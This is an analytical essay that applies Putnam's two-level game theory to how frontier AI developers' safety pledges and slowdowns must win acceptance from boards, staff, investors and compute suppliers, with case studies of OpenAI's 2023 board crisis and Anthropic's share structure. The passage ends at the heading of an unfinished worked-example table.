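# Two-level games and the internal ratification of AI developers' safety pledges

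## What a two-level game is and how it applies to an AI company

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader bargains with outsiders and must also win acceptance from their own side. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) to describe heads of government, who negotiate with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. The heads of companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models are now in a similar position, because they have begun to promise rivals, governments and the public that they will slow down.

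On Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The heads of these companies depend on many other people to carry out a slowdown. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had by then moved from expanding the models' capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. If those engineers had refused the transfer or left for a competitor, Amodei could still have announced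 a delay, but he would have had fewer people to do the work he wanted the time for.

### The company as a single actor

Writers on AI competition often leave such people out and use a single-actor model, in which a company has one set of preferences and makes one decision. One such model is the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) compares regulators and AI firms to the players in a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first and the other responds.

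A forum post, *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, has the model in its barest form. A company gains from joining a safety scheme if

V₀ + ΔV·c − C − p·F > 0

Here c is the share of relevant frontier AI capacity that is in the scheme and can be credibly verified, V₀ + ΔV·c is the value of membership, C is the cost of taking part, and p·F is the expected penalty even for an honest member. The company joins only once c exceeds (C + p·F − V₀)/ΔV, so its decision depends on how much capacity other companies have brought in. With the post's illustrative values (V₀ = 0, ΔV = 0.80, c = 0.6), membership is worth 0.48, in units that could represent billions of euros.

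Suppose the costs and the expected penalty come to 0.40. The company is 0.08 better off, so it joins. But suppose the investors bear all of the 0.40 and see little of the 0.48, because most of the value lies in a lower risk to everybody. They may withhold the next round of funding, and the positive total won't help the chief executive. Putnam similarly argues that the outcome inside a country depends on who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, and very little on the national total.

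He also had evidence that leaders spend much of their effort dealing with their own side. Robert Strauss, the US representative in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said that he negotiated as much with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied international crises, began by assuming that each state acts as a single actor, but found that the top decision-makers disagreed among themselves in half of their cases.

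The single-actor model is still useful. It explains well why companies are reluctant to slow down alone, and people inside the companies describe that reluctance in the same way. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise starts from a race in which companies put the next product ahead of safety. But the model can't explain how a pledge could fail when the person who made it wants to keep it.

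### Putnam's terms

Putnam divides negotiation into two stages. Level I is the bargaining between the negotiators, which ends in a tentative agreement. Level II is the separate discussion on each side about whether to accept it. He separates them only to make the explanation simpler. In practice, negotiators consult their own side beforehand, and the talks can end before anybody votes if they expect a refusal at home.

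Ratification is any process, formal or informal, by which the people whose cooperation an agreement needs accept or reject it. Each group of these people is a constituency. Both sides must accept the identical agreement, so a constituency that amends the text has rejected it unless the other side consents to the change. A side's win-set is all the agreements that its constituencies would accept in a yes-or-no vote. When they vote, they compare the proposal with the no-agreement outcome, which is what they expect to happen if they refuse, rather than with a better deal that nobody has offered.

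Wage bargaining is a familiar case (the figures here are invented). A union's negotiator and a firm's negotiator discuss a pay rise. The union's members must vote for any deal, and the firm's board must approve it. If either refuses, the no-agreement outcome is a strike. The board would accept any rise up to 6 per cent, and a majority of the members would accept 3 per cent or more. The two win-sets overlap between 3 and 6 per cent, so any rise in that range can become a contract. The size of the union's win-set depends on how much its members fear a strike. Putnam observes that members of two-earner families should be readier to strike than sole breadwinners; the more of them there are, the higher the rise a majority will hold out for.

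This leads to the first of his two main propositions, that larger win-sets make agreement more likely, other things being equal, because an agreement must lie inside both sides' win-sets.

The second concerns the terms. Suppose the union changes its rules so that ratification takes two-thirds of the votes, and only a rise of 5 per cent or more can win that many. The range of possible contracts shrinks to between 5 and 6 per cent, which excludes the outcomes the firm liked best. The union's negotiator can now say, truthfully, that he would be glad to take 4 per cent but could never get it past his members. He gets better terms because the union's win-set is smaller, an advantage that Thomas Schelling had described nearly thirty years before Putnam. If the union then requires unanimity, and its most stubborn member wants 7 per cent, the win-sets no longer overlap and the strike begins. Putnam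 draws the same sequence as a line on which one side moves its minimum twice, gaining better terms the first time and causing deadlock the second.

Because a vote can fail, Putnam distinguishes two kinds of broken promise. Voluntary defection is breaking a promise one could have kept, because one gains by breaking it. The firm defects voluntarily if it signs for 4 per cent, has both the money and its board's approval, and then pays 2. Involuntary defection is breaking a promise because one's own side refuses to carry it out, as when the union's leader agrees to 4 per cent and then loses the vote. The prisoner's dilemma describes the firm's defection but not the union leader's. Negotiators worry about both. After the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter said that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver".

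Involuntary defection requires uncertainty, because negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never agree to a deal that was bound to fail ratification. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a defection was voluntary or involuntary, so a leader who has simply changed his mind has a reason to blame his own side.

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on the power and preferences of the constituencies, the rules by which they ratify, and the negotiator's tactics. One of these tactics is the side payment, in which the negotiator gives a constituency something unrelated to the content of the agreement to win its consent.

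### Why the theory can cover companies

Putnam's article is about diplomacy, but his basic scenario applies more broadly to negotiators for "two organizations" whose members must ratify the agreement. His examples include heads of government, labour and management, party leaders in a coalition, and a finance minister negotiating with the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Part of the idea came from industrial relations. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie published *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* in 1965, and Mayor writes in *Remembering Robert McKersie, who reshaped how we understand negotiation* that the book changed how people teach and practise negotiation. It separated four processes in labour disputes. In distributive bargaining the parties divide a fixed amount, and in integrative bargaining they look for ways to enlarge it. Attitudinal structuring concerns how the parties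 come to feel about each other. Intraorganisational bargaining is what a negotiator does with his own side, and Putnam's Level II derives from it. McKersie told MIT Sloan that the last two were less well known and "probably where we really plowed new ground". According to *The Evolution of the Behavioral Theory in the Workplace*, he and Walton had also added a chapter on international relations and civil rights, so the theory had been extended beyond labour disputes well before Putnam took it up.

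Putnam also took from them a distinction between two kinds of internal conflict. In a boundary conflict, as in most wage disputes, the members want much the same thing but differ over how much to risk for it. In a factional conflict, they want different things, and the negotiator is caught between them. Some members are then likely to support an outside demand, which can make an agreement easier to reach. An AI company whose researchers want more caution than its investors has a factional conflict.

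The theory's broad notion of ratification is the part that matters most for companies. Ratification does not require a vote. If the unions of an indebted country withhold their cooperation from an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the IMF, Putnam counts that as failed ratification. The process does not have to be democratic either. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Putnam requires only that one can weigh the different forms of power against one another. Engineers at an AI company do not vote on training schedules, but they can work slowly, work around a rule or resign.

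Scholars of business negotiation have already extended the theory from states to firms. In *Level II Negotiations* (2012), Sebenius used Putnam's scheme to examine how one side can help the other deal with opposition "behind the table". *Better Deals Through Level II Strategies* (2014) lists a boss, a board and an investor group among the constituencies a negotiator may have to satisfy. No published study appears to apply the theory to AI companies, however. The mapping in the table is an inference from Putnam's general scenario, and its value depends on how much it explains.

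| Term | In an AI company |
|---|---|
| Level I | The bargaining between the company's leader and rival developers or governments |
| Level II | The decision inside the company, and among its backers, on whether to accept what the leader agreed |
| Constituency | Staff, board, investors or suppliers of computing power, where the pledge needs their cooperation |
| Ratification | A board vote, but also researchers who follow a new rule and investors who go on investing |
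| Win-set | All the pledges that these groups would accept |
| No-agreement outcome | What each group expects if the company refuses the pledge, such as a continued race or a stricter law |
| Voluntary defection | The leader could keep the pledge and breaks it because that pays |
| Involuntary defection | The leader means to keep the pledge and his own side will not carry it out |

One of Anthropic's recent rules is a good example of ratification without a vote. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work is exempt. A critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two. In practice, individual researchers will probably draw much of that line, and they would accept or refuse the rule by how they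 classify their own experiments.

The mapping also helps to sort obstacles by level. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Competition is a Level I problem, and a company can ease it by getting rivals to make the same promise. Pressure for profit comes largely from investors, at Level II, and a rival's promise removes only the part of that pressure that comes from fear of falling behind. Trump is a Level I counterpart whenever the companies need the government's help.

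### What companies pledge, and to whom

A pause stops specified training or release for a time, while pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while announcing the delay to Anthropic's own pretraining. The two positions are compatible because he had paused one training run while smaller internal research continued, and the purpose was to slow the company down, not stop it.

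A pledge's wording can decide whether it lies in the win-set. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories of the employees' statement, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. The trigger matters too, because some people who would refuse an open-ended halt may accept one that depends on a test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal under which developers would stop together once one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that a company should pause after such a finding.

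It also matters who receives the pledge. A pledge to rivals is closest to Putnam's scenario, because each company has its own Level II and all of them must accept the same terms. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the idea, as do Rosario reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). This is an opening offer at Level I, and no initial limit has been specified yet. Pledges of this kind are often conditional, binding a company only if named conditions hold, usually that its rivals do the same. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, was conditional, and *Same Song, New Ticker* complained that it would never have to be kept, since some rival would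 always refuse. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

When a company makes a pledge to a government rather than a competitor, the other side can ask for changes inside the company. The main example is the White House Accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. With the board review, the companies' representatives have promised something that only the directors can do. The government also has a Level II. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, while the Democrats who won the midterm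 elections in November may want more of them.

When an AI company makes a pledge to the public, it has no negotiating partner, so only half of Putnam's model applies. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access inside the company) without negotiating with another party, and the six-week delay was also unilateral. The staff, the board and the investors can still refuse to carry out such a pledge. But Putnam's rule that one side cannot amend an agreement without reopening the talks does not apply, because there were no talks. Amodei said in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and the company decides for itself what would satisfy it.

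## Who can block a pledge inside an AI company

Besides the reassigned engineers, Anthropic's directors and investors could have undermined its six-week delay. The directors could have overruled Amodei, and investors could have made it harder for the company to raise money. A group has a legal veto if a statute, charter or contract entitles it to stop a decision regardless of what others want. It has a practical veto if the decision would fail or become too expensive without its cooperation, even if no document gives it that power. Either can defeat ratification in Putnam's broad sense. At OpenAI in November 2023, different groups held the two vetoes. The directors used their legal veto, and most of them lost their seats within five days.

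### OpenAI in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, which sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's six directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. They had no comparable duty to investors. The directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, but it had no board seat. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

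On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI said Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only just before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers, including Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

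By Saturday investors were pressing the directors to take Altman back, and the share sale was in doubt. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the directors had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business or safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

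On Monday employees signed a letter threatening to join that group unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everybody. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 had by the evening. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. According to press reports, the directors had meanwhile asked Amodei to take over and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined.

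On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised OpenAI's staff that Microsoft would match their pay. Late that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. The employees' share sale went ahead early the next year.

Nobody had the legal power to reverse the dismissal. The directors gave way because their no-agreement outcome had worsened while the staff's had improved. On Friday, an employee who resigned in protest would have had to look for another job and miss out on a share sale. By Monday, the same employee could join Microsoft, a rich company with plenty of computing power, and keep the same colleagues and leader. The directors could no longer expect to have a working company if they held out. According to the staff letter, they had told executives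 that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft's offer meant that the work would continue even if OpenAI collapsed, at a company the nonprofit did not control.

It is unclear from the letter why people signed it. Loyalty to Altman, the money from the share sale, anger that the directors had explained so little and pressure from colleagues all gave them reason to sign.

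The dispute was over Altman's dismissal, not a pause or any other safety pledge, so it also does not show that the staff opposed caution. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner gave a somewhat different account that year, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the staff were judging the removal of a leader by directors who had hardly explained themselves. They might well have accepted a pause that Altman himself proposed. The case shows only that nearly the whole staff, with another employer ready to take them, can overturn a decision that the board had every right to make.

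It also shows how quickly the people who ratify can change. A rival that had negotiated with OpenAI on Thursday 16 November would have needed the consent of a different board by the following Wednesday. In Putnam's version of the game, the constituencies mostly stay the same while the leader negotiates. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, a study of American and North Korean nuclear policy from 1994 to 2008, considers that account of ratification underdeveloped. He treats a government as the agent of domestic principals, who can differ from one period to the next, and he expects a leader to try to bypass a principal who would refuse the deal. In his two cases, changes in who the principals were and what they would accept were crucial to the fate of several agreements.

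### What each constituency can withhold

A board can refuse to approve a pledge, and it can dismiss the chief executive who made it. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, directors have the authority to manage the company's business or oversee those who do. They can act quickly, in a single meeting. But they can't train a model, run a safety test or keep an engineer from leaving. A trust or foundation that appoints directors has less direct control, because it has to persuade or replace them before anything changes.

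Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. This allows the directors to accept an expensive pledge but does not oblige them to. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Under the Delaware statute, members of the public cannot sue to enforce a company's public purpose. Shareholders can, if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the directors have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Both a six-week delay and a refusal to delay would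 probably pass that test.

A shareholder who controls more than half the votes can usually replace directors, block a merger and defeat any proposal from other shareholders. The charter sets out these powers and determines whether the shareholder has to wait for a meeting to use them. Shareholders cannot direct researchers' daily work by voting, so a controlling shareholder who wants to cancel a pledge has to work through the board, unless they also manage the company.

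Research staff can withhold their labour and knowledge, and their power rests almost entirely on the threat to leave. How quickly they can leave for a rival depends partly on where they live. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can move to a rival within days. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had such agreements with some staff in London for as long as a year. Researchers' power also depends on how much rivals want to hire them. Meta spent much of the summer of 2025 recruiting researchers from rivals with very large pay offers, so other researchers could see how much they might earn by leaving.

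An employee who resigns alone can protest a company's decision but usually can't block it. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for a slower pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, but Anthropic kept building models. The 700 people who signed at OpenAI had a veto because the company could not have operated without them. A much smaller group might also have one if only its members knew how to carry out a large training run.

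The staff's veto is also stronger against some pledges than others. If a chief executive orders a pause that the researchers hate, they cannot continue the training run themselves, because the chief executive controls the computers. Their only effective response is to leave for a company that has not paused, and that response is much less effective if every rival has paused too. They can more easily defeat a promise to spend the pause on safety work, because they can stay and do that work badly.

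Investors can withhold new money during negotiations that last weeks or months, but the threat is serious only if the company needs the money soon. Existing shareholders can sell their shares on a stock exchange within seconds. This takes no cash from the company, but it lowers the share price, which makes the next fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of what employees own. Investors' written rights range from a vote at the annual meeting to a contractual say over particular decisions. For most investors, these rights matter less than the ability to put their money elsewhere.

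Compute suppliers can withhold chips and data-centre capacity, but their contracts set delivery and payment terms, so a supplier that cut off a company over a pledge it disliked would risk a lawsuit. It can more easily decline to expand the contract or put another customer first when capacity is short. A company that wants to pause needs little from its supplier, since it can leave the machines idle or give them other work. The obstacle is that it must still pay for them. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts, for example, are noncancelable. Suppliers may also have other ties to the company. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, its largest investor and the prospective employer of its staff, and it influenced the result mainly as a prospective employer.

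### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The legal powers at Anthropic are unusually spread out. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which registered its shares for public sale with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and listed them on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It has five classes of share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out:

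| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | No ordinary vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

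Class F has only one share, whose votes adjust so that it always holds 50.1 per cent of the total. If the Class A shares had a million votes, the Class F share would have about 1,004,000, and doubling the number of Class A shares would double that figure. Anthropic can therefore issue new shares without reducing the founders' voting power, and public investors cannot outvote the Class F share on these matters even if they all agree.

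The seven founders each have one vote and decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. Any four of them can therefore direct more than half of the company's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Amodei alone cannot. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the vote of the ordinary (Class A) shareholders. So if one founder left and the other six split evenly, the ordinary shareholders would decide.

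Sources differ on the size of the founders' voting bloc. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report from before the listing, put it at 51.1 per cent of the votes, whereas accounts based on the prospectus give 50.1 per cent for the Class F share. According to Financial Express, each founder has also kept ordinary shares amounting to about 3.2 per cent of Class A, which carry 1.6 per cent of all votes. If all seven voted these shares in line with the Class F share, which nothing obliges them to do, they would control 61.3 per cent of the votes (50.1 + 7 × 1.6).

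The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board through its single Class T share, and Founder LLC and the other shareholders elect the rest. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. It doesn't run the company or set its strategy. To dismiss Amodei, it would have to act through the directors it elects.

Suppose the founders wanted to abandon a pause and the trust wanted to keep it. The Class F share would not settle the dispute, because shareholders do not vote on training schedules. The trust could tell its directors its view and replace any who disagreed, and the new majority could then overrule or dismiss Amodei. But Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, are all founders. The directors would be giving orders to a company whose most senior technical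 people opposed them and could leave. OpenAI's directors were in much the same position in 2023.

People have long argued over whether the trust could survive such a fight. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the design described a safeguard for investors that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders act against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

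The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) have since defended the same safeguard from the investors' side in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, where they call it a "kill switch". They worry that Anthropic and OpenAI take billions from people who want a profit and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up. They compare this with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where, in their view, special guardians of the social mission harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. The forum post treats the switch as a defect, but both accounts have the same legal premise, that a trust that a supermajority of investors can remove has a veto only as long as those investors tolerate it.

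Both arguments predate the listing, which changed who would have to agree. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, whose say comes from their Class E shares, side with them. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan for an employee share class that would break ties on some corporate issues. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal say in a decision about who governs the company, which staff rarely have.

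Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, rather than one per person. This gives more weight to people who have given away much of their stake, who might worry less about the share price and more about the company's purpose. But they might also want their donations to be worth as much as possible, which would make them care more about the share price.

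The trustees' expertise matters as well as their powers. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board has a separate safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. People with these backgrounds may be good at asking whether Anthropic has followed its own procedure. But they would have to rely heavily on the company's researchers to judge whether a model is safe enough to end a delay, and that reliance gives the researchers more practical power.

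This arrangement is not permanent. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment and the Class E shares lapse. The trust would keep its power over the majority of the board, and the Class A holders would elect the other directors and decide general matters. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace the directors they elect. An outsider who accepts a long-term pledge from Anthropic therefore relies partly on how long the founders stay.

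### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. By OpenAI's account at the time, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the business and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors owning the rest. The Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

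The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to a public statement by Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. No equally specific power appears in the accounts of Anthropic's prospectus. The committee can veto releases but not pauses, so Altman would not need its permission to promise rivals that OpenAI would hold back a model. The committee could help enforce such a promise by blocking the model's release, provided its members saw a safety reason to do so.

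The new structure makes the Foundation's legal rights clearer than they were in 2023, but the directors still depend on employees who can quit together, which is the weakness that defeated the old board.

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure because it is a unit of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each and together have held a little over half of Alphabet's votes, according to its proxy statements (the documents it sends shareholders before annual meetings). According to a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years over a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks without granting it.

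If Hassabis promised rivals a pause, he would be like a minister whose draft agreement still needs his government's approval. Pichai and Alphabet's board could reject it for reasons unrelated to DeepMind, such as the needs of Google's search business. Google, not Google DeepMind, signed the White House Accord. But once Alphabet agreed, few others could block the pledge. Alphabet can pay for research out of advertising revenue and designs many of its own AI chips, so it depends less than Anthropic or OpenAI on outside investors and suppliers.

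The legal position is simplest at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60 per cent of the votes, according to the company's proxy statements. The directors could legally refuse his pledge, but he could replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, observes that Anthropic's arrangement has something in common with Meta's. The difference is that Zuckerberg can act without first persuading three colleagues.

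Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still eventually cost a company money. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised such policy issues at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shareholders may not have caused the settlement, but it shows that a majority of the votes cannot protect a founder from courts and regulators.

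### Who holds which veto

The next table compares the legal and practical vetoes. The legal column follows from the arrangements described above. The practical column is a judgement about who could make a pledge fail, and it would change if a company ran short of money or its staff couldn't find jobs elsewhere.

| Company | Legal veto | Practical veto |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; the trust, by replacing directors; the founders, only on matters that go to shareholders | Research staff; the founders, as senior managers; investors and compute suppliers over a long pause |
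| OpenAI | The board; the Foundation, by replacing directors; its safety committee, over releases only | Research staff, above all if one employer would take them together; investors and compute suppliers, since it needs more of what both provide |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board; Page and Brin, through their votes | Research staff |
| Meta | Zuckerberg; the board, as long as he leaves it in place | Research staff; chip suppliers, to a lesser degree |

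The table lists research staff as able to block a pledge in practice at all four companies, but not legally at any of them. Anthropic's Class E shares come closest to an exception, but they give employees a say in who governs the company, not in what it promises. Outsiders who read only the charter are therefore more likely to overlook research staff than any other group. Staff are also the hardest group to consult, because no single representative can accept a pledge on their behalf.

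Employees' preferences can change as a company grows. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company as saying that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Five unnamed sources can't establish what the whole staff would accept, but a leader who assumes that employees will welcome a slowdown because the first hundred would have may be counting on support that no longer exists.

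Anthropic shows how investors can have a practical veto without a legal one. Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power and have invested billions in it, hold shares without ordinary votes. Amazon's influence comes from its contracts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis of other companies' filings by capefearadvisors, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity and expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing. Amazon could not vote against a pause, but it could be less generous when the two companies next negotiated.

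The next talks over computing capacity might be a year away, and a veto is of little use against a pledge that ends before anyone can exercise it. During Anthropic's six-week delay, the directors could have met and the engineers could have resigned, but investors had little immediate hold over a company that already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A year's pause would give investors time to sell, sue or refuse new money, and it would run into the talks over computing capacity. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, and again after that, it will need the consent of more groups each time.

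## Working out which pledges would be accepted

In Putnam's account, how long a delay those groups would accept depends on what they want, whom they side with, the rule they use to ratify, and how the leader handles them. Each has a counterpart inside a company.

### Preferences, rules and tactics

The people who lose least if the talks fail are the hardest to win over, like the two-earner families in the wage dispute. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they do sign. By analogy, an AI company that pays for its research out of another business should be slower to join a pause. That prediction holds only moderately well for Meta and Google, which both rely largely on advertising revenue. Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*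 (2026), but Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported one.

Preferences also affect who takes part. People who would lose a lot from an agreement usually oppose it more actively than people who would gain a little support it. If a pledge stops a training run, the team responsible for that run has more reason to object than thousands of colleagues whose work hardly changes. A chief executive who only counts supporters and opponents may therefore overestimate the pledge's support.

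Disagreement inside a company can give its leader more agreements to choose from, as Putnam shows with a voting example. Suppose rivals will accept either a cap on the computing power used for training or a limit on using AI to do AI research. Among the staff, 45 per cent would accept only the cap, 45 per cent would accept only the research limit, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each proposal then beats no agreement by 55 per cent to 45, so the leader can sign whichever the rivals prefer. If 90 per cent of the staff would accept only the cap, the leader could sign only the cap.

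US treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the same share the union needed from its members, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In a company, each additional group with a veto either shrinks the win-set or leaves it unchanged. Some agreements also have to pass through several stages, as a pledge by Hassabis would. For example, a change to European farm policy needed the consent of every member government, and some of those governments first had to persuade their coalition partners.

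A rule can also prevent amendments. After Congress refused to carry out a concession that American negotiators had made in the trade talks of the 1960s, it agreed in 1974 to vote on whole trade agreements without changing them. It also set up committees through which the affected industries could follow the talks. A chief executive could ask the board for the same kind of vote and consult senior researchers on the drafts. If the directors could amend the pledge, they might approve a pause but delete the outside checks that had persuaded a rival to join.

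A leader can use side payments and personal goodwill to win ratification. President Carter's staff offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaties ratified. Putnam argues that such a payment is valuable only if it changes the result, so one to a senator who would have voted yes anyway is wasted. As an example of goodwill, he cites car workers who did not understand or agree with a profit-sharing plan but would go along with it because Walter Reuther, their union's leader, wanted it. Altman may have had similar goodwill among OpenAI's staff in 2023.

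### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company. An AI company and a rival are discussing a joint pause of *d* months. Each of the company's constituencies gains

a·d − b·d²

from the pause and accepts it if this is at least r, the value it puts on no agreement. The benefit grows by a each month. The cost depends on b and grows with the square of the length, so a pause twice as long costs four times as much. This is plausible because a company can catch up after a few weeks, but over many months it may lose customers for good.

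| Constituency | a | b | r | Pauses it accepts |
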